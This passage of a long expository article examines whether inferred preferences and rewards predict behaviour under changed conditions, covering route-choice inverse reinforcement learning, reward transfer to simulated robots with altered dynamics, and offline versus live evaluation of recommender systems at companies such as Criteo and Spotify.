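A model that only stored how often drivers make each turn would still predict that 65% of them take the local road, for the same reason that the copied reward kept predicting a left turn toward a closed bridge. It would also have no frequencies for a road that does not exist yet. The reward model, by contrast, can predict that 31% of drivers would take a new nine-minute road from the suburb to downtown if it opened while the bridge still stood. As with BART, this forecast assumes that the formula includes every important quality of the new option.

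In this small example, a researcher could predict the effect of the closure without a reward function. Under IIA, the ratio of long-way drivers to highway drivers stays the same, so deleting the bridge route and rescaling the other two shares gives the same forecast as the reward function would. The researcher needs the reward function when few or no past trips used the routes that drivers will take after the change.

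IIA may also lead to wrong predictions here. The bridge route and the long way share the local road, so people who like that road may stay on it after the closure. Later versions of recursive logit, including a nested one, relax IIA.

### New trips on old roads

The best-known early study is *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), in which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues recorded the trips of 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh for 12 weeks. They described each route by 22 quantities, such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of left turns. They used 20% of the usable trips to estimate how much weight drivers gave each quantity, then tested the model on the other 7,403.

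Given only a trip's start and end points, the model predicted a route that matched, on average, 79% of the actual route's distance. The fastest route, calculated from road speeds, matched 72%. The model's route matched at least 90% of the distance on 53% of trips, compared with 43% for the fastest route.

Ziebart and colleagues held out trips but not drivers, weeks or roads, so a driver's favorite route could appear in both the training and test sets. Still, a model with only 22 weights for kinds of road can hardly memorize individual routes. It can also assign a reward to a road that nobody has driven on, so it was well suited to a test on a changed network, but the study did not include one.

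A test on a changed road network could have helped settle a disagreement between maximum-entropy IRL and a rival model that Ziebart and colleagues compared with it. In the rival model, drivers judge each turn by the best route that follows it. Suppose three routes are equally good and two of them start on the same road. The rival model gives those two routes 25% of drivers each and the third route 50%, whereas maximum-entropy IRL gives each route a third. Ziebart and colleagues regard the uneven split as a fault, but it is more sensible than the even one if the two routes differ by only a block, just as red and blue buses should not count as separate alternatives to a car. If one of those two routes closes, both models predict an even split between the remaining routes. Maximum-entropy IRL thus predicts that traffic on the third route will rise by half, while the rival model predicts no change.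 The two models had similar accuracy on the Pittsburgh trips, at 79% for maximum-entropy IRL and 77% for the rival.

*A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (Zhao and Liang, 2022) replaced the fixed weights with a neural network, so the reward for a road could depend on the trip's context, such as the distance to the destination. Zhao and Liang used 24,470 taxi trips on 712 road links in Shanghai. They tested the model first on randomly held-out trips and then on trips to destinations that did not appear in the training data. It predicted routes better than recursive logit and the other models in both tests.

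Predicting routes to a new destination is a harder test than predicting a new trip, but it does not require a reward function. Zhao and Liang also trained a simpler network to copy drivers' turns directly, using the same information about the destination. With 1,000 training trips or fewer, it did much worse than the model with a reward at unfamiliar destinations, but with 10,000 it did about as well.

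In an appendix, the researchers deleted one link from the map and showed how each model's predicted routes changed for one pair of start and end points. They updated inputs such as the remaining distance but did not retrain the models. The new routes looked reasonable, but the link had not really closed, so there were no actual routes to compare them with. The researchers left tests on new networks and in new cities to future research.

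In the largest study, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Barnes, Abueg and colleagues used a road network with about 200 million segments. They collected two weeks of trips, fitted their models to trips from some dates and tested them on trips from others, using the same map for both. The table shows how often each method predicted the exact route for car trips in nine metropolitan areas.

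| Reward | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% |
| Fastest route with hand-set penalties | 42.7% |
| Learned weights on road features | 45.5% |
| Neural network using road features | 46.3% |
| Neural network plus an adjustment for each segment | 50.3% |

Worldwide, the full model matched 49.6% of routes exactly, compared with 42.8% for the hand-set penalties.

In the nine areas, more than half of the improvement over the hand-set penalties came from the last step, which gives each road segment its own adjustment. A new road would have no such adjustment, so this part of the improvement could not carry over to it.

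Some of the adjustments also compensate for map errors instead of measuring preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes. The model learned a large bonus for that segment, which canceled the penalty for private roads. If Google corrected the map without refitting the model, the leftover bonus would make the road look too attractive.

Barnes and colleagues trained a separate model for each region and found that the models were less accurate when tested in other regions. They attribute this to local preferences, but differences in traffic or map quality could have the same effect.

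Transport researchers who use recursive logit often run a similar test. For example, *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020) repeatedly holds out a random fifth of the recorded trips in Borlänge, Sweden.

### Simulated closures and unfamiliar cities

A few studies do change the network. *Network learning via multi-agent inverse transportation problems* (2016) closes one link in a small simulated network, leaving two of the three routes. The link costs estimated before the closure were consistent with every traveler's new choice, while a multinomial logit model predicted the route shares with some error. But the travelers were simulated, so the result can't show that real drivers' costs stay the same when a link closes.

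*From Optimization to Prediction* (2025) tests a neural network after randomly disabling two or three road links, and again on altered versions of a standard test network based on Sioux Falls, without retraining it for the newly disabled links. The model is designed to solve the traffic assignment problem, which is to calculate how a given number of trips will spread over a road network. It does not infer preferences from drivers' choices, so success would show only that it had learned to do this calculation for new road networks.

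Moving a model to another city changes every road. In *GTG*, Wang, Lin and Li (2025) used trips from one city to learn how a road's travel cost depends on its position in the network. They then generated routes in a second city, using its map but none of its trips. Their data came from Beijing, Xi'an and Chengdu. They report that their model performed much better in the new city than existing models did, but this is a fairly weak comparison because, they say, existing methods rely on the layout of the city they were trained on.

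Wang and colleagues assume that drivers in different cities weigh the drawbacks of a route in the same way. The model must also predict how fast traffic moves in the new city, so if it failed, it would be hard to tell whether this assumption or the predicted travel times were wrong.

Tran and colleagues conclude in their review that evidence "remains limited for actual interventions and transfer across networks". Their table of twelve representative studies lists no forecast of how travelers responded to a real closure, toll or new road. They do not claim the review is exhaustive, so it may have missed such forecasts. They recommend testing models on such changes without refitting them. If no real change is available, they suggest altering a simulated network while keeping known preferences fixed.

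They also warn against representing a closure as a large penalty in the reward, because the model would then predict that a few drivers still use the closed road. The model should instead omit that road from the list of available turns.

Drivers' response to a toll is harder to predict than their response to a closure. In the four-link example, predicting routes after the bridge closes requires no new estimate, because the weight on minutes already determines the value of the remaining routes. Predicting the response to a toll also requires a weight on money, and the road features listed in the Pittsburgh, Shanghai and Google studies do not include a price. A researcher would have to take the value of drivers' time from another study or estimate it in a place that already has tolls.

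### The collapse of a bridge in Dresden

The Carola Bridge in Dresden collapsed early on September 11, 2024. It had carried 30,000 to 32,000 vehicles a day, as well as two tram lines. *How did the Urban Network Flow Adapt* (Ijaradar, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the city's road sensors to compare traffic in the three weeks before and after the collapse.

Most of the traffic moved to the two closest bridges. The table compares the measured increases with a baseline forecast that divides the same total increase between the two bridges in proportion to their earlier traffic. The earlier traffic is calculated from the increases and percentages that Ijaradar and colleagues report.

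| | Vehicles a day before | Measured increase | Baseline increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albert Bridge | 17,500 | 13,900 (79%) | 7,600 (43%) |
| Marien Bridge | 28,800 | 6,100 (21%) | 12,400 (43%) |

A logit model with the bridges as options and no information about where trips began and ended would have the same error as the baseline because of IIA. A recursive logit could do better, since it calculates the detour for each trip separately. Dresden would have been a good place to test this, but Ijaradar and colleagues aimed to describe the traffic and did not test a route model.

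A route model could also have predicted the split between bridges correctly but overpredicted the total traffic. The number of vehicles crossing the river fell by about 8,000 a day, while the use of park-and-ride lots, where drivers switch to public transport, rose by up to 188%. A model that takes the number of car trips as given would predict no fall. Some of the missing drivers may have used a motorway bridge outside the range of the sensors, but others probably changed their mode of travel or stayed on their side of the river.

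### Apps, congestion and learning

Many drivers follow a navigation app, so their routes partly reflect the app's recommendations. This is a particular problem for the Google study because it used only trips recorded while the app was giving directions. Tran and colleagues point out that such routes may not reveal the population's preferences.

Suppose commuters can choose between a scenic route and one that is five minutes faster, and those who decide for themselves split evenly because the scenery is worth five minutes to them on average. If an app recommends the faster route and 60% of commuters follow it automatically, 80% end up on that route. A logit model fitted to their trips would estimate that the faster route's utility is 1.39 higher than the scenic route's, when the true difference is zero. Its forecasts would be accurate as long as the app kept recommending the faster route,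 but would fail if the city persuaded the company to keep traffic off that road.

Errors in estimated travel times can also be mistaken for preferences. Barnes and colleagues estimated travel times from past traffic, but the drivers may have been reacting to live conditions. If they avoided a road because of a traffic jam, that choice could be modeled as a dislike of the road itself.

A closure changes travel times as well, because the diverted drivers slow each other down. In the four-link example, the model with recomputed values predicted that 82% of drivers would take the highway. Suppose the highway takes an extra minute for every 10 percentage points that its share rises above the original 35%, while the long way around doesn't slow down. The highway's share then settles at about 67%, and the highway trip takes just over 13 minutes. The forecast of 82% would be 15 points too high even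 though the model had drivers' preferences exactly right. A researcher could check the preferences separately by running the model with travel times measured after the closure, much as Pathak and Shi used Boston's actual applicants.

Drivers also need time to learn about a change. Ijaradar and colleagues contrast planned roadworks, which people can prepare for, with sudden failures such as the 2007 collapse of the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis, which interrupted more than 140,000 trips a day. Traffic may take a long time to settle after a sudden failure, so a forecast's measured error depends on when researchers collect the data.

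On the first morning after the bridge closes in the four-link example, 65% of drivers who haven't heard about it will take the local road, as the memorized turns predict, and discover the closure at the junction. Once everyone knows, the share taking the local road falls to 18% if traffic flows freely and to about 33% if the highway slows down as described.

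## Learned rewards moved to a robot with different dynamics

Researchers tested the route models mostly on new trips over the same roads, because they can't close a bridge at will. In a simulation, they can move a wall or disable a robot's leg, then check whether a reward learned beforehand still produces the right behavior. These changes alter the dynamics, the rules for where each action leads. The demonstrator, usually called the expert, is software that pursues a reward the researchers wrote, so they can score the results against the true reward.

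### A correct ranking from a wrong reward

Suppose a traveler at A can go north to X or south to Y. Being at X is worth 1 and being at Y is worth 0, so north is the better choice. IRL might produce a reward that assigns 1 to going north, −10 to going south and 10 to leaving Y. The table compares this learned reward with the true reward before and after someone swaps the two destinations.

| | Total for north | Total for south | Better choice |
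|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, original map | 1 | 0 | North |
| Learned reward, original map | 1 | −10 + 10 = 0 | North |
| True reward, destinations swapped | 0 | 1 | South |
| Learned reward, destinations swapped | 1 + 10 = 11 | −10 | North |

On the original map, the two rewards give identical totals, so no amount of data from that map could distinguish them. After the swap, north leads to Y, and the learned reward gives 1 for going north plus 10 for leaving Y.

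The −10 and +10 are an example of potential shaping, which changes a reward as follows:

$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\beta\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Φ can assign any number to each situation. Potential shaping adds β times that number to the reward when the agent arrives in a situation and subtracts the number itself when the agent leaves, so the additions cancel along the way. In the example, β is 1, and Φ is −10 at Y and zero everywhere else. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which behavior is best.

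That proof holds for any dynamics if the −10 is given for arriving at Y. The learned reward fails because it gives the −10 for going south, even after going south no longer leads to Y. The copied reward in the bridge example has the same fault in an extreme form.

### The maze and the ant

In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) proposed fixing this by making the learned reward depend only on the situation. Such a reward can't reward the act of going south, so it can fit the traveler's choices only by making X worth more than Y. It then gives the right answer after the swap.

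Their method, adversarial IRL, trains two programs against each other. One imitates the expert, and the other, the discriminator, classifies individual moves as the expert's or the imitator's. The first program then adjusts its moves to make them harder to tell from the expert's. To classify a move, the discriminator uses a score of the form

$$f=g(s)+\beta\,h(s')-h(s)$$

where *g* is the learned reward and *h* soaks up any potential shaping. After training, the researchers keep *g* and discard *h*.

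They ran two transfer tests. In the first, a moving dot had to reach a goal in a small maze. During training it had to pass a wall on the left, but in the test the wall had moved and the only way through was on the right. In the second, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forward, and the researchers then disabled and shrank its two front legs. In both tests they trained new behavior on the learned reward in the changed environment. For comparison, they also trained on the true reward, and transferred the behavior learned by GAIL, a method that imitates the expert without estimating a usable reward. Fu and colleagues report these average scores over five runs, where higher is better:

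| | Maze with moved wall | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| Adversarial IRL, situation only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Adversarial IRL, situation and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL, behavior transferred directly | −29.9 | −58.8 |

With the situation-only reward, the maze agent did almost as well as with the true reward, and the disabled ant earned about two fifths of the benchmark score by turning to face forward and crawling with its hind legs. With the other methods, the maze agent kept heading for the old path, which was now blocked, and the ant did not move forward at all.

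On a separate imitation benchmark with an undamaged ant, GAIL scored 1,359, adversarial IRL with actions 1,239, and the situation-only version 1,089. The ranking was reversed on the disabled ant, so the method that was best at imitation transferred worst. Similarly, Choi's best-fitting model of Minnesota mothers made the largest error in predicting their hours.

Later researchers got mixed results on the same tests. *f-IRL* (2020) reports that adversarial IRL did not reach the published performance on the disabled ant. *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) came closer, with 112 on the ant and −8.87 in the maze. A variant that gives each situation its own weight scored 298 on the ant, near the original benchmark for the true reward.

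*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds more complicated mazes and an ant with legs twice as long. It traces some poor transfer to the reinforcement-learning algorithm used while learning the reward, and recommends using a different algorithm for training in the new environment. The test result therefore depends on the choice of algorithm as well as the learned reward, just as the BART forecast depended on walking times. A low score may mean that the learned reward is wrong, or that the algorithm failed to find the behavior that maximizes it. Training on the true reward with the same algorithm helps distinguish these explanations.

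### What one environment can reveal

Fu and colleagues prove that a learned reward that depends only on the situation transfers to any dynamics under two conditions. First, the true reward must also depend only on the situation. Second, chains of links must join all the situations in the original environment, where two situations are linked if some situation can lead to either of them in one step.

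The first condition seriously limits models of people. In the retirement models, for example, men dislike working, which is an action. A model whose reward ignores actions would have to explain their behavior some other way.

If the reward may depend on actions, many candidates remain. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all the rewards that fit the behavior of an expert who follows the logit rule:

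$$r(s,a)=\log \pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

Here π is the probability that the expert chooses action *a* in situation *s*, and *v* is the value of being in a situation. For any choice of *v*, the formula returns a reward that fits the expert's behavior perfectly. Setting every value to zero gives the copied reward. In the earlier example with ten situations, the data left ten numbers undetermined, which are the values of *v*.

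These candidates still agree about some policies. Suppose a fee lowers the payoff from going north by 2 on the original map. The total for north becomes −1 under both the true and the learned reward, while south stays at 0, so both predict a switch to south. Their predictions also agree when any known amount is added to an action's reward, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. The 1982 retirement bonus was roughly this kind of change, if the researcher knows how much the men valued money.

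A percentage change, by contrast, can lead to a wrong prediction. Suppose a subsidy covers half the cost of going south. Under the true reward, going south costs nothing, so the traveler still goes north. Under the learned reward, the cost falls from 10 to 5, the total for south rises to 5, and the model predicts a switch that won't happen. For dynamic discrete choice models, the economists Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues derived conditions that let a researcher check whether a particular prediction is the same under every reward that fits, even when the data cannot determine the reward.

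*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows that a learned reward can be relied on under new dynamics in general only if the data determine it up to a constant. The paper also considers experts who obey a safety limit. A researcher who ignores the limit can still fit the behavior, because IRL will represent the limit as a penalty in the reward, but the penalty may be wrong once the limit or the dynamics change. The Minnesota models may have a similar flaw if their fixed costs of work stood in for a shortage of part-time jobs.

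The requirement is less severe if some error is acceptable. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) prove that a reward learned from one expert still works nearly as well when the dynamics change only slightly. A learned reward is therefore safer to reuse on a robot with a slightly heavier arm than on one missing two legs.

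### Watching the expert in several environments

In the A, X and Y example, observing travelers after the swap would show which learned reward is correct. Suppose the learned reward assigns 1 to going north, *c* to going south and −*c* to leaving Y. Every value of *c* fits the original map, including −10. After the swap, north totals 1 − *c* and south totals *c*, so south's total is higher by 2*c* − 1. The true difference is 1, so under the logit formula the researcher would see 73% of travelers go south and could infer that *c* is 1. North and south then have equal rewards, and Y is worse than X by 1, as it should be.

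Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments are enough to determine a shared reward up to a constant. Two experts in the same environment can also be enough if one is more patient than the other, because they then weigh immediate and future rewards differently.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to calculate whether experts are "sufficiently different" for the reward to be found. A researcher who knows the dynamics and discount factors arranges them in a matrix and computes its rank, the number of independent columns. With *n* situations and two experts, the reward can be found if the rank is 2*n* − 1. The researcher can check this before collecting any demonstrations. In 100 randomly generated tests with 18 situations and five actions, the rank was always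 the required 35.

Real environments often fail the test. If part of the situation, such as the weather or the business cycle, changes regardless of what the agent does, no number of experts can determine an unrestricted reward. Predictions may still be possible. Rolland and colleagues show that all the remaining candidate rewards predict the same behavior in a new environment if observing an expert there would not rule out any of them.

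One example is a simulated firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity rises and falls at random. The firm was observed at two levels of volatility, 0.02 and 0.04. The matrix had a rank of 552, below the required 799, so the reward remained undetermined, but the calculation showed that the firm's behavior was predictable even at a volatility of 0.6. The reward could be recovered exactly under the assumption that it was a weighted sum of output, capital and investment. Economists usually make this kind of assumption, which works only if the list of terms is right.

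The rank test can be misleading when there are few demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with one good situation and one bad one. The expert's actions have no effect on which situation comes next in the first environment, and only a tiny effect in the second. The two environments together pass the rank test, but a reward with its sign reversed, which treats the bad situation as the good one, fits both experts almost perfectly because neither could show much of a preference. In a third environment, where actions matter, training on the reversed reward leads to very poor behavior.

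They therefore measure how different two environments are by an angle, θ, instead of a yes-or-no test. Their limit on the loss in a new environment is proportional to 1/sin²(θ/2), so halving a small angle makes the limit about four times as large. They checked this in a grid where wind pushed one expert north and the other east. Stronger wind made the two environments more different, and the learned rewards then worked better under a south wind that neither expert had faced. However, the guarantees are loose because their multipliers are so large that they are useful only when the fit to the experts is extremely close.

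### Choosing which environments to watch

If variety matters this much, a laboratory with a limited budget should choose its environments carefully. Changing an object's weight or friction is easy, but every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing the environment where the next demonstration is expected to reveal the most about the reward.

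The tests used small simulated environments with 20 situations and five actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations from a set of ten training environments and was then tested on 1,000 new environments. The table gives the worst loss across the new environments, multiplied by 100. Lower is better. In the "even" sets, the training environments all differed from one another to a similar degree. In the "uneven" sets, some revealed nearly the same information and others were unusual.

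| | Even set | Uneven set |
|---|---|---|
| Copying behavior from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| IRL from one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Imitating experts across environments | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL, most informative environment each time | 2.9 | 12.6 |

With demonstrations from only one environment, learning a reward did slightly worse than imitating the expert. In the even sets, most of the improvement came from seeing several environments, since imitation also improved greatly. In the uneven sets, cycling through the environments barely beat imitation from one environment, while choosing the environments carefully made a large difference.

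Unexpectedly, the method also made use of mazes that cannot be solved. When walls block every goal, the simulated expert moves at random, which shows that no square it can reach is worth more than any other. In these maze tests, the version that chose environments from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling did with 100.

Villin and colleagues tested only small environments where a computer can calculate the best behavior exactly. The ant test was far more complex, but its learned reward came from a single environment. Neither result shows how well rewards learned from several environments would transfer to a real robot.

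### When the model of the decision-maker is wrong

All these results assume that the researcher knows how the expert turns rewards into choices. If that assumption is wrong, the estimated reward can be wrong even with unlimited data. Suppose a traveler can visit a nearby café worth 4, or a better one worth 6 that takes one period longer to reach. The traveler halves the value of anything that comes a period later, so the better café counts as 3. The nearby café is worth 1 more to the traveler and gets 73% of the visits.

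A researcher who assumes that the traveler doesn't mind waiting will conclude that the nearby café is worth 1 more, and this model fits perfectly. When a shortcut then makes the two cafés equally quick to reach, the model still predicts that 73% of visits will go to the nearby one. But the better café now leads by 2 and gets 88% of visits. De Bresser's Dutch retirement model had a similar error, because a mistaken assumption about how long men expected to live distorted the estimate of their patience.

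Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate found that even a slight departure from the standard decision models can lead IRL to infer a reward with a very large error. Villin and colleagues' guarantees still hold when the expert departs from the assumed model, for instance by acting more randomly, but with an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the best behavior. These guarantees are most useful when the expert is nearly optimal, and people who misunderstand their pension or avoid learning the rules may not be.

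Observing several environments can at least expose a wrong model. Cao and colleagues point out that when two environments differ enough, either one reward fits the behavior in both, up to a constant, or none does. In the café example, a researcher who ignores impatience would infer that the nearby café is worth 1 more before the shortcut and 2 less after it. No single reward fits both, so something in the model must be wrong, but the researcher can't tell from this whether the traveler's tastes changed or the assumption about patience was wrong.

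The simulations show that IRL can recover a reward that works under new dynamics when the demonstrator maximizes a fixed reward. The ant's expert was a program that Fu and colleagues had trained on the same reward they later used IRL to find. In the tests by Villin and colleagues, the expert follows the assumed decision rule exactly. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that "humans do not follow this idealized mathematical model" and suggest that more flexible versions of the rule might describe people better.

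A test with people would have to work differently because there is no known reward to compare with the inferred one. Researchers could ask operators to demonstrate a task with one robot arm, infer a reward from those demonstrations, and use it unchanged to predict how the same operators would perform the task with a heavier or shorter arm. The operators would need time to get used to the new arm, so a prediction could look wrong on the first day and right a week later.

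## Recommender systems: offline evaluation and live experiments

The robot tests relied on simulated experts, but companies that recommend news, music or products routinely test their models on real people. A recommender system estimates what each visitor likes, usually from a log of past clicks, then follows a rule, called a policy, to decide what to show. Engineers first score a new policy "offline", using only the log. If it scores well, the company may run an A/B test, in which it randomly assigns visitors to the new policy or the old one and compares what they do.

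A/B tests often take weeks, so companies can't run one for every idea. *Offline Evaluation to Make Decisions About Playlist Recommendation Algorithms* (Gruson, Chandar and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an example from the music service Spotify, where 200 ideas a week are tested offline and the five to A/B test are chosen by their offline scores.

A new policy changes the options that people see, much as a new train line does. Predicting clicks under the new policy is therefore a test under changed conditions, and random assignment makes the outcome much easier to measure than BART's ridership. But some offline methods predict clicks without using the estimated preferences, so their success is little evidence that those preferences are right.

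### Scoring a policy on old clicks

The simplest offline method is to hide some of the logged clicks and check how often the new policy ranks the hidden items near the top. Its main weakness is exposure bias, since people can click only on what they see. Suppose a music service has never shown jazz to a listener who would love it. The listener's log contains no jazz clicks, so a policy that recommends jazz scores worse than one that repeats the old selection. A policy can therefore do well on this test by reproducing past recommendations, like the copied reward in the bridge example.

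A well-known failure of the method comes from news sites. *Offline and online evaluation of news recommender systems at swissinfo.ch* (Garcin, Faltings and colleagues, 2014) reports that recommending the most popular stories was the best strategy offline and the worst one live. A "context tree", which adapts to what a reader has just viewed, raised the click-through rate (the share of recommendations that people click) by up to 35%. *Predicting Online Performance of News Recommender Systems Through Richer Evaluation Metrics* (Maksai, Garcin and Faltings, 2015) describes three weeks of data from the same site under three live policies: the most popular stories, the context tree and a random selection.

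Maksai and colleagues explain that popular stories are easy to predict but pointless to recommend, because readers have already seen them elsewhere. Suppose 30 of 100 readers will open the day's main story from the front page. A policy that recommends this story is credited offline with 30 correct predictions. When the policy goes live, those readers still open the story from the front page and ignore the recommendation. The model correctly estimated what they wanted to read, but the offline score measured what people read without recommendations, while the live test measured clicks on recommendations.

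Maksai and colleagues therefore tried to predict the click-through rate from several offline measures together. Diversity and serendipity (whether a recommendation is both unexpected and useful) were about as important as accuracy. Engineers must first run one version of a policy live to learn how much weight to give each measure, then assume that the same weights hold for other versions.

Other comparisons have found similar reversals. In *Contrasting offline and online results when evaluating recommendation algorithms*, Stella, Rossetti and Zanker (2016) found that the ranking by offline accuracy clearly contradicted the ranking from an online study. Both evaluations used the same participants, so differences between people could not explain the result. *ZoRRO* (2026) compared three policies for six days on the website of the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet. The new system, ZoRRO, beat an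 established neural network called NRMS on held-out clicks, but NRMS had the highest estimated click-through rate in the live test.

Held-out clicks can still be informative. In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020), Krauth, Dean and colleagues tested 11 recommenders in six simulated environments and found that offline scores correlated with online performance. But further offline gains brought diminishing online gains, and the ranking of the recommenders depended on how much data they started with. The users were simulated, so the study can't show how often real people's clicks would agree with the offline scores.

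### Reweighting the log

Inverse propensity weighting corrects for exposure bias by giving more weight to items that the new policy would show more often. The estimated average reward of the new policy is

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i\mid x_i)}$$

Here *n* is the number of visits in the log, $a_i$ is the item that the old policy showed on visit *i*, and $x_i$ describes the visitor and the situation. The reward $r_i$ is 1 if the visitor clicked and 0 if not. Each π is the probability that a policy shows that item in that situation.

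Suppose the old policy showed item A on 100 of 1,000 visits and item B on the rest, and the new policy would show each item on half of visits.

| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Times shown by the old policy | 100 | 900 |
| Clicks | 20 | 90 |
| Weight | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 | 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 |
| Weighted clicks | 100 | 50 |

The old policy got 110 clicks, a rate of 11%. The forecast for the new policy is 150 clicks per 1,000 visits, or 15%. This forecast is correct if people who see A still click on it 20% of the time and people who see B still click on it 10% of the time.

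Much like the matching method in the welfare example, this calculation doesn't need a formula for utility, but it requires the old policy to choose partly at random and the company to record the probabilities. If the old policy never showed an item, weighting the data can't reveal how many clicks that item would have received.

The estimate also becomes less reliable as the two policies diverge. If the old policy had shown A on only 0.1% of visits, the weight would be 500. In 1,000 visits, A would appear about once. About four in five such logs would contain no clicks on A, so A would add nothing to the forecast. In the rest, each click on A would add 50 percentage points. The forecast would be right on average over many such logs, but the company has only one log to forecast from.

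Recommending several items at once makes this much worse. There are about 300 billion ways to fill five ordered slots from 200 items, so the old policy may have shown a given list very rarely or never.

Engineers often cap the weights to prevent a few clicks from dominating the result. But the cap mostly lowers the weights of items the new policy favors, so it can make a good policy look bad. With a cap of 2 in the example, A contributes only 40 weighted clicks and the forecast falls to 9%, below the old policy's 11%. Dividing by the sum of the capped weights (700) instead of the number of visits raises the forecast to 12.9%. This forecast correctly favors the new policy but still understates its advantage.

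### Thirty-nine tests at Criteo

*Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) compared these methods with 39 A/B tests at Criteo, an advertising company that recommends products. In one test, it found that the cap had to be below 100 to keep random error acceptably small, but above 10²³ to guarantee an acceptably small bias.

Rescaling helps, but it can fail when a policy affects some customers more than others. In an example from the paper, 10% of customers are registered and each is worth 10 under the old policy, while the others are each worth 1. A new policy raises the registered customers' value to 12, so the average rises from 1.9 to 2.1. Because the cap mainly affects registered customers, the rescaled estimate is 1.8, and the company would wrongly reject the policy.

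To fix this, Gilotte and colleagues rescaled the weights separately for each group of visits with similar expected rewards, or for each visit. The table shows how well each method predicted the change in clicks.

| Method | Correlation with live change | Predicted improvements that were real | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped weights | −0.15 | 28% | 64% |
| Rescaled overall | 0.24 | 47% | 33% |
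| Rescaled within groups | 0.36 | 53% | 28% |
| Rescaled for each visit | 0.49 | 56% | 16% |

Almost half of the improvements that the best method predicted were false alarms. Gilotte and colleagues consider this less serious than missing a real improvement, because a false alarm wastes only the time of an A/B test, while a good idea that fails offline may never be tested live. The correlations are also uncertain because there were only 39 tests, and the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

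Adding a preference model to the weighting method can reduce random error. The "doubly robust" version starts with the model's predicted clicks and uses the log to correct them. But in display advertising, people click on only about one recommendation in a thousand, so even accurate probabilities explain little of the variation in clicks, and the random error hardly falls. Another problem is that capping the weights makes the result depend heavily on the preference model. With a very low cap, the best score goes to the policy that always shows the item with the highest predicted chance of a click, whether or not the model is right.

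### Twelve playlist policies at Spotify

Gruson and colleagues had an easier problem, with about 200 playlists to choose from and a simplified model that treated each recommendation as independent of the others. They tested 12 policies on Spotify users in the summer of 2018. A recommendation counted as a success if the user saw a playlist and streamed at least one of its tracks for 30 seconds.

The study compared the live ranking of twelve policies with several offline rankings. The twelve policies form 66 pairs, and random guessing would order 33 of them correctly on average. The baseline policy came last in every ranking, so the final column leaves it out. The counts are calculated from the published rankings.

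| Offline method | Correct pairs, out of 66 | Correct pairs without the baseline, out of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights capped at 100 | 44 | 33 |
| Weights capped at 1,000,000 | 47 | 36 |
| Weights capped at 100,000, rescaled | 54 | 43 |
| Log of randomly shuffled playlists | 46 | 35 |

The rescaled method ranked the two best policies in the top two, but in the wrong order. With a cap of 100 and no rescaling, the policy that ranked first offline was the fourth-worst live, yet most of the differences between policies looked statistically significant. The shuffled log avoided exposure bias but covered only 6,285 sessions, because random recommendations make the service worse and Spotify could show them to few users.

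Even the best method greatly overstated the gains, predicting that the 11 new policies would beat the baseline by an average of 111% when the actual average was 41%. A forecast of no change would have had an average error of 41 percentage points, compared with 69 for the rescaled method. Part of this error may come from underestimating the baseline's success rate, which would inflate all the predicted gains because they are measured relative to the baseline. A forecast of no change also can't help a company choose which policies to test, which was the purpose of the exercise.

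The count of 54 correct pairs may also be slightly optimistic, because the researchers already knew the live results when they identified the best method. An engineer with new policies would have to choose the cap before seeing the live results.

### Simulated users

Held-out clicks and reweighting cannot predict how people will respond to something they have never seen. Several companies have tried asking a language model to play a customer. Like a preference model, the language model predicts a choice from a description of the person and the options, though nobody estimates a utility function for the simulated customer.

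Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, simulated 67 comparisons from past marketing tests at Amazon. These tests changed banners and other promotional material, not a recommendation policy. For each comparison, the researchers created 1,000 simulated customers, each based on a real participant, and asked them whether they would click on the old and new versions.

The simulation correctly predicted whether clicks would rise or fall in 70% of the comparisons, but always predicting a rise would have been right 57% of the time. The effects were so small and noisy that two runs of the same A/B test would agree on the direction only about 69% of the time. Hut and Masoero conclude that the 70% is not clear evidence that the simulation can distinguish good changes from bad ones, partly because it tended to predict too many rises.

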